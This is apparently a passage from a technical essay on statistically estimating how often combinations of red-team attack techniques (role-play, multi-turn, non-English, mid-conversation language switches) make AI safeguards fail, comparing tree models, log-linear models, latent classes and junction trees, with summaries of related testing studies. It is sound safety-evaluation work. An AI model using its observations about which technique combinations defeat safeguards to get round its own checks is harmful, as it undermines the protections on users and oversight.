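The tree goes wrong because it predicts each technique from a single neighbour, so it can't combine the evidence from several. Seeing one technique raises the probability that the attacker is an expert to 90%, which makes the next technique 82% likely. Seeing two raises it to 98.8%, which makes the next technique 89% likely, and the probability of each further technique stays close to 90%. The tree's estimate for the next technique stays at 82% however many have been seen.

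The tree's error grows with the size of the combination. For three techniques together, the tree estimates 33.6% when the true share is 36.5%, a difference few teams would notice. For twenty, it estimates 1.2% when the true share is 6.1%. A tree that looks accurate when checked on triples can therefore still be badly wrong about long combinations. With ten techniques, the total dependence is 2.99 nats, of which the tree's nine links capture 2.00.

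If the team had recorded whether the attacker was an expert, a tree linking that attribute directly to each technique would represent the dependencies exactly. When nobody recorded the cause, a team can try to infer it from the pattern of the other attributes, using methods such as those in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2010).

### Attributes that cause failure together

So far, the attributes have described only failures. If a single tree also includes failure as an attribute, it has to treat the attributes linked to failure as unrelated once the outcome is known. Varando, Bielza and Larrañaga (2015), in *Decision Boundary for Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers*, show what this implies for predictions. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of failure are

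ln[P(F) / P(not F)] + Σ ln[P(x_i | F) / P(x_i | not F)]

where the sum runs over the attributes linked to failure. Each term depends on one attribute, so the effects add on the log-odds scale, as in the simplest logistic regression. Attributes with no direct link to failure don't change the prediction at all once the linked ones are known.

Suppose a safeguard works well within any one language but fails when the language changes during a conversation, and suppose the only languages used are English and Korean. The team records whether the opening message and the final request are each non-English. The safeguard then fails when exactly one of the two is non-English.

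If the team made each message non-English in half of its attempts, independently of the other, attempts would fail 50% of the time whether or not the opening was in English. The same would be true of the final request. All three pairs of attributes would have zero mutual information, so the tree would lose the entire total dependence of 0.693 nats and predict a 50% failure rate for every combination. The same problem occurs with less extreme rates. If the failure rate is 20% after a change of language and 5% otherwise, the tree predicts 12.5% for every combination.

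With a different mix of attempts, the tree includes links to failure but can still make wrong predictions. Suppose each message is non-English in only 30% of attempts. Most non-English openings are then followed by an English request, so 70% of attempts with a non-English opening fail, compared with 30% of those with an English opening. The same rates apply to the final request. The tree links both attributes to failure and adds their effects, so it predicts an 88% failure rate when both messages are non-English, even though those attempts never fail.

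| Non-English messages | True failure rate | One tree, each message non-English in 50% of attempts | One tree, each in 30% | Separate trees for failures and non-failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 100% | 50% | 58% | 100% |
| Both | 0% | 50% | 88% | 0% |

Choosing different numbers for the links can't fix this. Suppose a model with additive effects gave positive log-odds of failure to the two combinations with exactly one non-English message, and negative log-odds to the other two. The two positive values would add up to twice the baseline, plus each attribute's effect when present and its effect when absent. The two negative values would add up to the same total, which is impossible because one sum is positive and the other is negative.

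*The Representational Power of Discrete Bayesian Networks* (Ling and Zhang, 2002) proves a general version of this result. In a Bayesian network, the attributes that an attribute directly depends on are called its parents. A tree gives each attribute at most one parent. Ling and Zhang show that a network with at most k parents per attribute can't represent the pattern for k + 1 attributes, in which the outcome switches whenever one of them changes.

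Separate trees for failures and non-failures solve the problem for two attributes. The opening and the final request are always in different languages among failures and always in the same language among non-failures, so one link in each tree is enough to represent its group. Bayes' rule then gives the correct failure rate for all four combinations.

The same remedy fails for three attributes. Suppose a system fails when one or all three of them are present, and passes when none or two are. Each attribute occurs in half of the attempts, independently of the others. Four combinations make up the failures, in equal shares:

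- only the first attribute
- only the second
- only the third
- all three

Among both the failures and the non-failures, any two of the three attributes occur together 25% of the time, exactly as often as independence predicts. Both trees therefore treat the attributes as independent, give each of the eight combinations a share of 12.5%, and predict a failure rate of 50% for each, although the true rates are all either 0 or 100%. A model needs a term for all three attributes together to represent this pattern.

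The perfect switching patterns in these examples are probably rare in red-team data, but imperfect interactions can also make a model that only adds effects inaccurate.

### When a small departure from a tree does a lot of damage

Whether a distribution that is almost a tree leads to almost correct estimates depends on how one measures the error. Boix-Adserà, Bresler and Koehler (2021), in *Chow-Liu++*, judge a model by the error in its worst pair table. For each pair of attributes, they add up the absolute differences between the model's four shares and the true ones, and divide by two. For evenly split attributes, this is half the error in the correlation. They prove that an arbitrarily small departure from a tree can make the method of Chow and Liu fail badly by this measure, even if every pair table it is given is exactly right.

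Their construction has two long rows of yes/no variables. For example, each row could be one AI judge's grades of the 100 turns of a conversation as harmful or harmless. Each judge's grades on neighbouring turns have a correlation of 0.99, and the two judges' grades on the same turn have a correlation of 0.98. A tree that treats the two judges as identical matches every correlation in the data to within 0.02, so the data are very close to a tree.

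Chow and Liu's method takes the strongest links first, so it links each judge's grades from turn to turn, which uses 198 links and leaves only one to connect the judges. Even if that link falls in the middle of the conversation, the path between the two judges' grades on the last turn runs back 50 turns, across to the other judge and forward another 50. The correlations along that path multiply to 0.36, but the true correlation is 0.98. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that choosing other numbers for these links would not help much. Some pair table remains wrong by at least 0.05, however small the departure from a tree.

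As Chow and Liu proved, their method still finds the tree with the smallest divergence. The tree that treats the judges as identical has infinite divergence because it assigns zero probability to disagreements between them, which occur about 1% of the time. So the tree that best fits the whole table can fit particular pairs poorly.

*Learning a Tree-Structured Ising Model in Order to Make Predictions* (2016) had earlier found Chow and Liu's method robust in simulations that added random departures to trees of six variables. As the sample grew, the error in the pair tables settled at about the size of the departure. The two results are compatible because the failure requires many strong links in a row, which let small mistakes add up over a long path. Boix-Adserà and colleagues find that weak links do not cause it. For ten attributes with correlations of 0.3 or 0.4, I would worry much more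 about loops and hidden causes than about this failure. A team that grades every turn of long conversations has more reason to worry about it.

The replacement algorithm, Chow-Liu++, first runs the standard method and keeps only the weak links, those with a correlation of at most 0.1. It uses the strong links only to sort the attributes into groups. Within each group, it builds a new tree using the distance −ln ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two attributes. These distances add along a path because correlations multiply. The algorithm chooses links that keep the distances between far-apart attributes approximately right, then joins the groups with the weak links it kept.

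The guarantee is as follows. If every estimated correlation is within ε of its value in some tree model, the algorithm returns a tree whose worst pair table is wrong by at most Cε. The constant C doesn't depend on the number of attributes or the strength of the links. When the true distribution is not a tree, let Δ be the error of the best possible tree in its worst pair table. With enough data, the error for any k attributes is then at most

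C × k × 2^k × (Δ + ε)

The value of k × 2^k is 24 for three attributes and 10,240 for ten, so the bound is useful for long combinations only if the data are extremely close to a tree.

Chow-Liu++ also can't reduce Δ. If three attributes all have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the best tree sets its two links to 0.62, which gives the dropped pair a correlation of 0.38, so all three are off by 0.12. The theorem assumes that ε is below 0.00001, and estimating correlations that precisely would take roughly ten billion failures. The result shows how errors grow with the number of attributes, but it doesn't give a red team a usable margin of error.

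### Errors in both directions

A model's shares add up to 100%, so whenever a tree underestimates one combination, it must overestimate another. Trees therefore don't always err on the safe side, nor do they always underestimate by a predictable factor.

Both errors can be large in the same model. In the example with experts and novices, the tree's estimate of the share of failures with all ten techniques is less than half the true share. If the tree's links form a chain, its estimate of the share with the first five techniques in the chain and none of the last five is 1.8%. The true share is 0.0006%, about 3,000 times smaller, because an expert would rarely leave out five techniques and a novice would rarely use five. Multiplying the tree's estimates by a safety factor to improve the first would make the second worse.

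A team that needs a worst case can calculate bounds instead. Padmanabhan and Natarajan keep a tree's pair tables but drop the assumption that unlinked attributes are related only through the path between them. Their method quickly finds the exact highest and lowest possible probabilities that at least k attributes occur together, even for many attributes. With tables for all pairs, the problem becomes intractable in general as the number of attributes grows, and even checking that the tables are compatible is hard. Ten attributes are manageable because a standard linear program can handle 1,024 unknown shares.

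For the developer's triple, the two linked pair tables allow anything from 0 to 14%, and the third table narrows this to between 2% and 8%. The tree's 7% could therefore be up to 5 points too high or 1 point too low. For the ten techniques, any tree's nine pair tables allow a share from 0 to 41%. Using all 45 pair tables lowers the upper limit only to 40%, so even if we knew every pair table exactly, we would know very little about how often all ten occur together.

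## What do richer models add, and what do they cost?

Pair tables alone leave a wide range of possible shares for long combinations, so any single estimate depends on a model's assumptions. Richer models relax the tree's assumptions by using the pair tables it leaves out, adding a hidden cause, or adding tables for three attributes at a time. All of them have more parameters to estimate from the same failures.

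### Using every pair table

A log-linear model writes the logarithm of each combination's share as a sum of terms. With terms for every attribute and every pair, it is

ln P(x) = c + Σ λ_i(x_i) + Σ λ_ij(x_i, x_j)

where c makes the shares add up to 1. A tree has the same form, but with pair terms only for its links. The all-pairs model for ten yes/no attributes has 55 parameters and reproduces all 45 pair tables. It assumes only that there are no interactions among three or more attributes.

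It is also the maximum-entropy distribution for those pair tables, meaning the least predictable distribution that matches them. To see why, let Q be any other distribution with the same pair tables. Since ln P contains only terms for single attributes and pairs, its average is the same under Q as under P, namely −H(P). Therefore

D(Q‖P) = H(P) − H(Q)

A divergence is never negative, so H(P) is at least as large as H(Q).

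The usual way to fit the model is iterative proportional fitting, which rescales the cells to match one pair table after another. In the running example, the eight cells start at 12.5% each. Matching the table for role-play and multi-turn lowers the triple to 10%. The cells with both role-play and non-English now total 20%, but the total in their pair table is 14%, so the next step multiplies them by 0.7 and the triple falls to 7%. The cells already match the table for non-English and multi-turn, so the procedure stops at 7%, the same estimate as the tree's.

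The two models can differ when the dependencies between attributes form a loop. Suppose three attributes each occur in half of the failures, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. After the procedure matches two of the pairwise tables, it estimates that all three attributes occur together in 28% of failures, the same as the tree model. Matching the third table raises the estimate to 34%, but the first table no longer matches, so the procedure has to cycle through the tables again. It converges to 31%, which is correct if there is no three-way interaction.

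Adding more pair tables doesn't make the estimates reliable for long combinations. In the example with expert and novice attackers, all ten techniques occur together in 17.4% of failures. The tree underestimates this rate at 8.4%, and the all-pairs model overestimates it at 22%, though with a smaller error.

### When zeros leave no estimate

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. In a sparse table, such parameters may not exist. *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (Fienberg and Rinaldo, 2012) shows that for some patterns of empty cells, the likelihood keeps rising as parameters move toward infinity and never reaches a maximum.

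An empty cell in a pair table always has this effect in the all-pairs model. But the problem can also occur when every pair table is full. Fienberg and Rinaldo give an example by Haberman with three yes/no attributes and two empty cells at opposite corners of the table. In red-team data, it could look like this:

| Attributes present | Failures |
|---|---|
| Role-play and multi-turn only | 4 |
| Non-English and role-play only | 3 |
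| Non-English and multi-turn only | 1 |
| Role-play only | 6 |
| Multi-turn only | 4 |
| Non-English only | 2 |
| None | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

Every pair occurs at least once, but the fitted share for the triple is still zero, the same as the raw count. Raising it without changing a pair table would mean taking the same amount from the cell with none of the attributes, which is already at zero. A tree with role-play in the middle puts the triple's share at 4/20 × 3/13, or 4.6%. A red team could easily meet this pattern, since safeguards may well handle plain English requests in a single turn best.

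The 20 coded failures from the section on smoothing also have two empty cells, but the all-pairs model still has an estimate there. It puts the triple at 4.7%, compared with the tree's 7.5%. Only one of the 20 failures was both non-English and multi-turn, so the all-pairs estimate could not exceed 1/20, or 5%. That one failure, in the weakest pair table, largely determines the result.

Checking the pair tables for zeros catches few of the zero patterns that leave no maximum-likelihood estimate. For three attributes with four values each, Fienberg and Rinaldo count 113,740 minimal patterns of this kind, and only 48 of them produce a zero in a pair table. They also report that virtually all the software available at the time failed to detect the problem and gave the wrong number of degrees of freedom. *Polyhedral conditions for the nonexistence of the MLE for hierarchical log-linear models*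 provides an algorithm that detects the problem and identifies the cells responsible.

Trees are easier in this respect because they are decomposable models, whose estimates have an explicit formula. According to *Parameter Redundancy and the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-linear Models* (2019), the estimate for a decomposable model exists whenever the tables the model uses contain no zeros.

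Many analysts add a small constant to empty cells. Fienberg and Rinaldo are highly sceptical of this because it hides which parameters the data cannot determine. A Bayesian prior also produces estimates for those parameters, but these estimates come from the prior, not the failures. A team that reports such an estimate should say so.

### Adding chosen three-way terms

A log-linear model can also include a term for three attributes at once. Iterative proportional fitting then matches the table of all three attributes instead of their three pair tables.

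A three-way term doesn't help with the developer's triple. With only three attributes, the term turns the model into the full table, so the estimate is the raw share, 0 of 20. The term is more useful for larger combinations. If a team has enough data on role-play, multi-turn and non-English together, it can use that data to help estimate combinations that also include a type of harm and a writing style.

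Ten attributes have 120 possible triples, and adding a term for each would raise the number of parameters from 55 to 175. If a team tests each triple at the 5% level and none of the interactions is real, it can expect about six false discoveries. The team can limit false discoveries by choosing a few triples in advance, for example based on how a safeguard works, or by penalising extra terms.

### Latent classes

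A latent-class model assumes that each failure belongs to one of a few unrecorded groups, and that the attributes are independent within each group. With two groups and ten yes/no attributes, the model has 21 parameters: the size of the first group and ten rates for each group. The expert and novice example has exactly this structure, so with the right parameters the model reproduces all 1,024 shares, including the 17.4%.

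*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the idea with two coins. Someone picks one of the coins, tosses it three times and records the tosses but not the coin. The standard fitting method is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates two steps:

1. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each failure belongs to each group.
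2. Recalculate the group sizes and rates, and count each failure in every group in proportion to those probabilities.

Suppose the first guess is that the two groups are equally large and that each technique appears at a rate of 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. A failure with eight of the ten techniques then has odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, of belonging to the first group, so it counts as 0.92 of a failure in that group and 0.08 in the other. With enough data, the rates move toward 0.9 and 0.1 over many rounds. But if both groups start with the same rates, the algorithm splits every failure equally between them and stays at the independence estimate. It can also stop at a local optimum, so analysts run it from several starting points.

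Sparse data cause two further problems. If a group is small and none of its failures shows a given technique, the estimated rate of that technique in the group is zero, and the team has to smooth it like any other share. The team also needs failures that are each coded on at least three attributes, because more than one set of groups usually fits the pair tables. In the expert and novice example, one two-group model that fits all 45 pair tables puts the share of failures with all ten techniques at 8.4%, and another puts it at 39%.

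The developer's example is an exception. Subtracting the independence estimates from the pair shares gives covariances of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02. For any two groups that explain these covariances, the part of role-play's variance that lies between the groups must be

0.08 × 0.06 / 0.02 = 0.24

The total variance of role-play is also 0.24 (0.40 × 0.60), so the groups must be the failures with role-play and those without it. This is the same model as the tree, so the triple's share is still 7%.

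### Mixtures and averages of trees

The attributes may also depend on each other within each group. Experts might use role-play to set up long conversations, while novices paste a role-play prompt into a single message. Role-play and multi-turn would then go together only among experts. Meila and Jordan (2000), in *Learning with Mixtures of Trees*, allow for this by giving each hidden group a tree with its own links and pair tables:

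P(x) = w₁T₁(x) + w₂T₂(x)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the sizes of the groups. For ten yes/no attributes, the model has 39 parameters, with 19 for each of the two trees and one for the weights. If neither tree has any links, the model reduces to a latent class model with two classes.

The fitting procedure is again EM, except that the second step runs Chow and Liu's method for each group, weighting the failures by their probability of belonging to it. This makes the search for links fast, but the result may be only a local optimum. Meila and Jordan also present faster algorithms for sparse data, but these don't reduce the number of failures a team needs. If 100 failures split evenly between two groups, each tree is fitted to the equivalent of only 50. The upward bias in the estimated mutual information of an unrelated pair then doubles to 0.010 nats.

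A single tree can change with small changes in the data, so a team can average trees fitted to bootstrap samples. The team draws many samples with replacement from the recorded failures, each the same size as the original set, then fits a tree to each and averages the trees' estimates. Bracha and Chechik (2018), in *Informative Object Annotations Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, used such an average for the same reason when modeling which labels occur together in images.

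If 70% of the developer's bootstrap samples produced the tree that estimates 7% for the triple and 30% produced the one that estimates 5.3%, the average would be 6.5%. Averaging is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about the links, but it can't capture a dependence that every tree misses. In the loop of three attributes with correlations of 0.5, all three trees estimate 28% for the triple, so their average is also 28%. Each pair's correlation averages 0.42, because one of the three trees drops that pair's link and gives it a correlation of 0.25.

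*Tractable Bayesian Learning of Tree Belief Networks* (2013) averages over every possible tree. All the trees share one set of parameters, so the average has far fewer parameters than a mixture in which each tree has its own. The proposed fitting method also reaches only a local optimum.

### Junction trees

A junction tree links small groups of attributes instead of single attributes. Its width is the size of the largest group minus one, so an ordinary tree has width one. A junction tree of width two consists of triangles, in which each new attribute depends on two that are already directly linked.

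For ten yes/no attributes, the first triangle has seven free parameters. Each of the other seven attributes adds four, one for each combination of values of its two neighbours, for a total of 35. The share of a combination is the product of its entries in the triangle tables, divided by the product of its entries in the pair tables where triangles overlap.

A junction tree can therefore use the evidence from two attributes at once. In the expert and novice example, 36.5% of failures have any given three techniques and 41% have any given two. The chance of the next technique after two is 0.365/0.41, or 89%, and the estimate for all ten is

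0.365 × 0.89⁷ = 16.2%

This is close to the true 17.4%, even though the model has no hidden groups.

Srebro (2013), in *Maximum Likelihood Bounded Tree-Width Markov Networks*, extends Chow and Liu's calculation to these models. Each linked pair still reduces the divergence by its mutual information, and each triangle adds a correction:

correction = total dependence among the three − sum of their three mutual informations

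If the developer's triple has a true share of 7%, the correction is −0.006 nats, which exactly cancels the mutual information of the third link, already accounted for by the other two. If the true share is 2%, the correction is +0.181 nats. In the example where a safeguard fails when the language changes, the three pairs contribute nothing, so the triangle contributes all 0.693 nats.

Srebro proves that finding the best network is NP-hard even for width two, so probably no fast method always finds it when there are many attributes. Karger and Srebro devised a fast approximation in 2001, but for width k it guarantees only 1/(8^k k!(k+1)!) of the best possible reduction in divergence, or 1/768 for width two.

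*Methods and Experiments With Bounded Tree-width Markov Networks* (Liang and Srebro, 2005) found in experiments that the algorithm with this guarantee did no better than a simple greedy version without it. Adding one attribute at a time worked better than both. The problem also becomes easier if the attributes have a natural order, such as grades for successive turns of a conversation. *Efficient Learning of Optimal Markov Network Topology with k-Tree Modeling* (2018) shows that if the network must include a chain through all the attributes, an algorithm can find the best such network in polynomial time for any fixed width.

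With ten attributes, computing time is a minor concern because the about 1.1 billion possible networks of triangles are all built from the same 120 triples. The shortage of failures matters much more, because maximum likelihood always adds as many links as the width allows, even when the data don't support them.

Liang and Srebro measured the effect on 28 public data sets. They fitted models to 90% of each and calculated the average log-likelihood of the remaining 10%. The table shows the results for a single model of all the attributes. Values closer to zero are better.

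| Width | Fit to training data | Fit to new data | Fit to new data, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −23.27 | −24.48 | −24.37 |
| 2 | −20.88 | −26.89 | −23.82 |
| 3 | −18.41 | −29.92 | −23.73 |

Without a penalty, wider models fit the training data better but new data worse. Weak smoothing probably caused part of the worse fit. Liang and Srebro added only 0.001 to each count, so a configuration missing from the training data got a tiny probability and a very bad score if it appeared later.

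The penalty for each extra parameter is ln(n)/(2n) nats, where n is the number of failures. Closing a triangle of yes/no attributes adds two parameters, so the total penalty is 0.046 nats with 100 failures and 0.007 with 1,000. If the true share of the developer's triple is 8%, closing the triangle gains 0.014 nats, which exceeds the penalty only with the larger sample. If the true share is 2%, the gain is 0.187 nats, and 100 failures would usually be enough to justify the extra parameters.

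Richer models can work well without a penalty when data are plentiful and the dependencies are complex. Liang and Srebro also drew 10,000 training records from ALARM, a known network that researchers often use as a test. The fit to new data improved from −16.89 at width one to −15.26 at width two and −14.48 at width five. The best possible value was −13.26.

### General Bayesian networks

In a general Bayesian network, an attribute can have any number of parents, and the share of a combination is

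P(x) = Π P(x_i | parents of x_i)

The arrows from parents to children must not form a cycle. A team can use what it knows about the attack to choose the arrows, and it can estimate different tables from different data sets.

In a Bayesian network, a yes/no attribute with k yes/no parents needs 2^k probabilities. If failure depends directly on role-play, multi-turn and non-English, the network has a separate failure rate for each of their eight combinations, estimated directly from the attempts with that combination. With seven parents, it needs 128 rates. Separate rates let the network represent any interaction among the parents, but some combinations still have few attempts. If nobody attempted a combination, its failure rate can't be estimated without a prior or a further assumption.

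Finding the best set of arrows for a general Bayesian network is also NP-hard, and many different sets fit a small sample about equally well.

### What the extra parameters buy

If a model is correct and has plenty of data, estimating its d parameters from n failures adds about d/(2n) nats to the divergence on average. The table uses this approximation to show how much divergence sampling error adds with 500 failures. The last two columns show what each model implies when its input tables are exactly right.

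| Model for ten yes/no attributes | Free parameters | Sampling cost in nats | Developer's triple, from pair tables | All ten techniques (true share 17.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 10 | 0.010 | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 19 | 0.019 | 7% | 8.4% |
| Two latent classes | 21 | 0.021 | 7% | 17.4% |
| Junction tree of width two | 35 | 0.035 | 2% to 8% | 16.2% |
| Mixture of two trees | 39 | 0.039 | 2% to 8% | 17.4% |
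| All pairs | 55 | 0.055 | 7% | 22.0% |
| Full table | 1,023 | formula does not apply | 2% to 8% | 17.4% |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to accuracy. A model with two latent classes has only two more parameters than a tree, but in the expert and novice example it removes the tree's entire loss of 0.99 nats. The all-pairs model has 34 more parameters than the latent-class model and is less accurate. If the true pattern were a loop without a hidden cause, the all-pairs model could easily be the better choice.

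For the developer's triple, the richer models either estimate 7% or do not narrow the range of possible values at all. Three models agree on 7%, but this is weak evidence because all three exclude the three-way interaction that could make the true share 2%. For larger tables, a team with a few hundred failures could reasonably start with a tree model and a model with two latent classes, then compare them on held-out data.

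### A simple model as the centre of a prior

A team can combine a simple model with the full table. To do this, it can centre the Dirichlet prior from the section on smoothing on a tree's estimate instead of the independence estimate. The smoothed estimate then depends mostly on the tree when there are few data, and more on the counts as they accumulate. With M = 20 and no triples among the developer's 20 coded failures, switching to the tree raised the estimate for the triple from 1.2% to 3.5%.

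The tree also gets a larger weight than the independence centre. For the same 20 failures, Fienberg and Holland's rule for choosing M gave the independence centre a weight of about 7 and an estimate of 0.6%. The tree is closer to the observed shares, so the same rule gives it a weight of about 22 and an estimate of 3.7%. A better centre therefore helps both because it starts nearer to the truth and because it keeps more influence over the empty cells.

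Unlike the tree alone, this estimator can capture a three-way interaction. Suppose the developer codes 200 failures and finds four triples, a raw share of 2%. With M = 20, the estimate is (4 + 1.4)/220, or 2.5%, while a tree fitted to the original pair tables would still give 7%.

The developer's tree comes from earlier campaigns, so the 20 new failures are separate evidence. If a team fits the tree to the same failures it later adds as counts, it uses them twice, and the posterior intervals will be too narrow.

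### A network built from expert judgement

Sometimes there are hardly any counts for the dependencies that matter. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each network starts from an AI system's performance on hacking benchmarks, which affects the number of attackers, how often each attacks in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.

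An attack succeeds only if every required step succeeds. The networks calculate the overall probability as

P(success) = Π P(s_i | s_(i−1), B)

where s_i is success at step i and B is the relevant benchmark result. If either of two techniques is enough for a step, the network combines them as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), with A and B here standing for the two techniques. This assumes that they succeed independently.

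The values for attacks without AI came from historical data and expert review. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, a ransomware attack. For each factor and benchmark level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors and five levels, each expert would have to make 50 such judgements. For the other scenarios, the team used language models in place of experts, and one human expert reviewed the estimates.

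Murray and colleagues then fitted a beta distribution to each judgement about a probability. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched over the range from a to b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value. Each simulation run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so an expert's pessimism about several factors affects all of them in the same run.

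The main statistical weakness is that each step in the network depends only on the one before it, whereas the exact formula conditions each step on all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues argue that the shorter version gives the same overall probability because a failure at any step ruins the attack. That is true if success at a step implies success at every earlier step, or if the experts answer as though it did. Otherwise, the network can miss a hidden cause such as the attacker's skill. In the expert and novice example, multiplying ten steps that each depend only on the previous one gives 8.4% instead of 17.4%. The benchmark result explains some of the dependence between steps, but it measures the AI system, not the attacker.

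Murray and colleagues call the network "somewhat underparameterized" and note that it cannot, for example, provide the probability of success in one tactic given success in another. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Red-team records could replace some of the judgements. If a team logged which steps each attempt completed, it could use the experts' distributions as priors and update them with the counts. Suppose the experts give a step an 80% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, and the team counts this judgement as 16 successes in 20 attempts. If ten logged attempts reach the step and three succeed at it, the estimate falls to (16 + 3)/(20 + 10), or 63%.

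## How well do results on one or two attributes predict larger combinations?

Most of the estimators so far assume that results for single attributes and pairs mostly predict results for larger combinations. Pair tables can't confirm this because they don't determine how often each triple occurs. Researchers can check it on a real system by testing every combination and comparing the results for large combinations with predictions from small ones.

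Combinatorial interaction testing, which engineers use on conventional software, relies on a related assumption that most failures come from interactions among a few conditions (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026, *TESTIFAI*). If a program crashes whenever two settings coincide, a set of tests that includes every pair of settings will find the crash. Testing every pair is not enough to estimate failure rates for larger combinations, because a model that fails in 5% of attempts with two attributes might fail in 8% or 40% of attempts that also have a third.

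### Predicting triples from pairs

Arif and colleagues tested five classifiers. Four recognise handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and objects in driving scenes, and the fifth judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. For each task, the team chose four perturbations, such as blur, brightness or typos, which change the input but should not change the correct answer. Each perturbation has six severity levels, from 0 (no change) to 5. Each test applies one combination of severities to every input in the dataset (between 1,000 and 12,630 inputs) and records the proportion that the classifier gets right.

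| Perturbations applied at once | Tests, with three to choose from | Tests, with four to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 15 | 20 |
| Two | 75 | 150 |
| Three | 125 | 500 |
| Four | | 625 |
| Total | 216 | 1,296 |

The team ran every test to get the true accuracies. They then trained a random forest on the tests with at most two perturbations and used it to predict accuracy on the rest. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the tests by a series of questions, such as whether the blur is above level 2. These decision trees are unrelated to the tree models in the earlier sections.

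With three perturbations, more than 90% of the forest's predictions were off by no more than 10 percentage points, and in two of the five tasks all of them were within 5 points. However, these figures cover all 216 tests, including 91 that the forest had trained on. If all the errors above 10 points were among the 125 unseen triples, they could affect up to 17% of those triples.

A harder check uses the 27 tests in which all three perturbations are at level 3 or above, none of which were in the forest's training data. The predicted average accuracy across these tests was off by at most 10.9 points in any task. Predictions for single tests can be further off, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

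Skipping the triples cut the number of classifications by 58%. The team also stopped each test once its accuracy had settled, which raised the reduction to between 62% and 83% in four tasks and made no difference in the fifth. Skipping large combinations eliminates a larger share of the tests as the number of perturbations grows. With four perturbations, only 171 of the 1,296 tests (13%) use at most two.

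A team with a fixed budget could instead spread its tests at random over the whole table. Arif and colleagues compared the two strategies at ten budget sizes, with ten repetitions each. They scored each strategy on the tests it had not used, so the forest trained on small combinations had to predict mostly large ones, whose accuracies vary more. Even so, starting with single perturbations and then adding pairs consistently gave a smaller squared error than random sampling. For most tasks, 20% to 30% of the table was enough for good predictions.

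### Why a forest, and what it cannot predict

Arif and colleagues preferred a forest to a Bayesian network because a forest doesn't require specifying which variables depend on which. In preliminary experiments, forests also needed less data than Bayesian networks, neural networks and boosted decision trees of similar accuracy. But all of these experiments used cells with many inputs each, so we can't tell from them whether a forest would beat a tree model with 19 parameters on a few hundred red-team failures.

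The team also chose the forest's settings by checking its predictions against the actual results for some triples, which a red team without data on triples couldn't do.

Forests have another weakness for safety work, which is that they can't predict a failure rate higher than that of the worst cell in their training data, because each tree predicts the average outcome within a group. In the developer's campaign of 1,000 attempts, the simplest regression estimates a failure rate of 5.2% for role-play with multiple turns, the highest of the three pairs, and 8% for the triple. A forest that had learned the single and pair rates perfectly could not predict more than 5.2% for the triple. This matters less in image tests, where two severe perturbations may already cause most of the damage.

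Arif and colleagues also describe a simpler rule for perturbations that act independently: multiply their accuracies. If three perturbations applied separately leave accuracy at 90%, 80% and 70%, the predicted accuracy with all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. A team can check the rule on pairs before relying on it for triples. If every pair passes, Arif and colleagues consider the triple "likely independent as well under realistic scenarios". The earlier example of a system that fails when one or all three attributes are present shows that this isn't guaranteed, though it may be a reasonable assumption for blur and contrast.

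The rule also needs a correction, because it counts the classifier's ordinary errors once for each perturbation. The driving classifier scores 82.2% on undisturbed images, so the rule would predict an accuracy of 0.822³, or 56%, for three perturbations that have no effect. To avoid this, a team can divide the accuracy under each perturbation by the undisturbed accuracy, multiply the ratios together, and multiply the result by the undisturbed accuracy.

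When failures are rare, the corrected rule amounts to adding percentage points, because (1 − f)(1 − g) is close to 1 − f − g if f and g are small. It therefore predicts 4.3% for the developer's triple, whereas the regression predicts 8%.

The forest's success probably depended on conditions that red-team data don't meet. Every pair of attributes had enough inputs to measure accuracy precisely. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 inputs, but it would be 13 with ten attempts. Correct and incorrect answers were also both common. An error of 10 points is tolerable if accuracies range from 40% to 95%, but it is larger than the developer's predicted failure rate for the three attributes together.

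Regular behaviour seems to improve prediction more than a large sample does. The forest predicted the two tasks with 1,000 inputs better than two others with ten times as many, and Arif and colleagues attribute this to more predictable responses to combined perturbations. They recommend spending a small part of the budget on triples if a team suspects that three attributes interact, since adding triples improved the forest's predictions. They leave recognising these interactions automatically to future work.

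### Accurate averages can hide failures

The forest predicts average accuracy over many inputs. An attacker may care more about whether some combination works on one request, and small tests can be much less informative about that.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied four models that answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions and applied five kinds of change to the image, such as blur or compression, and five to the wording, such as typos or random capitals. Each change had four strengths, so each question had 40 tests with one change and 400 that combined an image change with a wording change. They ran every test on all four models and collected 2.6 million answers.

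Their results let us test how well the effects of single changes predict the effect of combining them. Each accuracy is an average over the same questions, so we can add the average loss in accuracy from changing the image to the average loss from changing the wording and compare the sum with the loss when both change. The table shows this calculation next to the share of questions that passed every single-change test but failed under at least one of the 400 combinations.

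| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy with both changes, predicted by adding losses | Accuracy with both changes, observed | Passed all single tests but failed a combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3% | 38.7% | 38.6% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1% | 66.7% | 66.6% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.5% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 26% |

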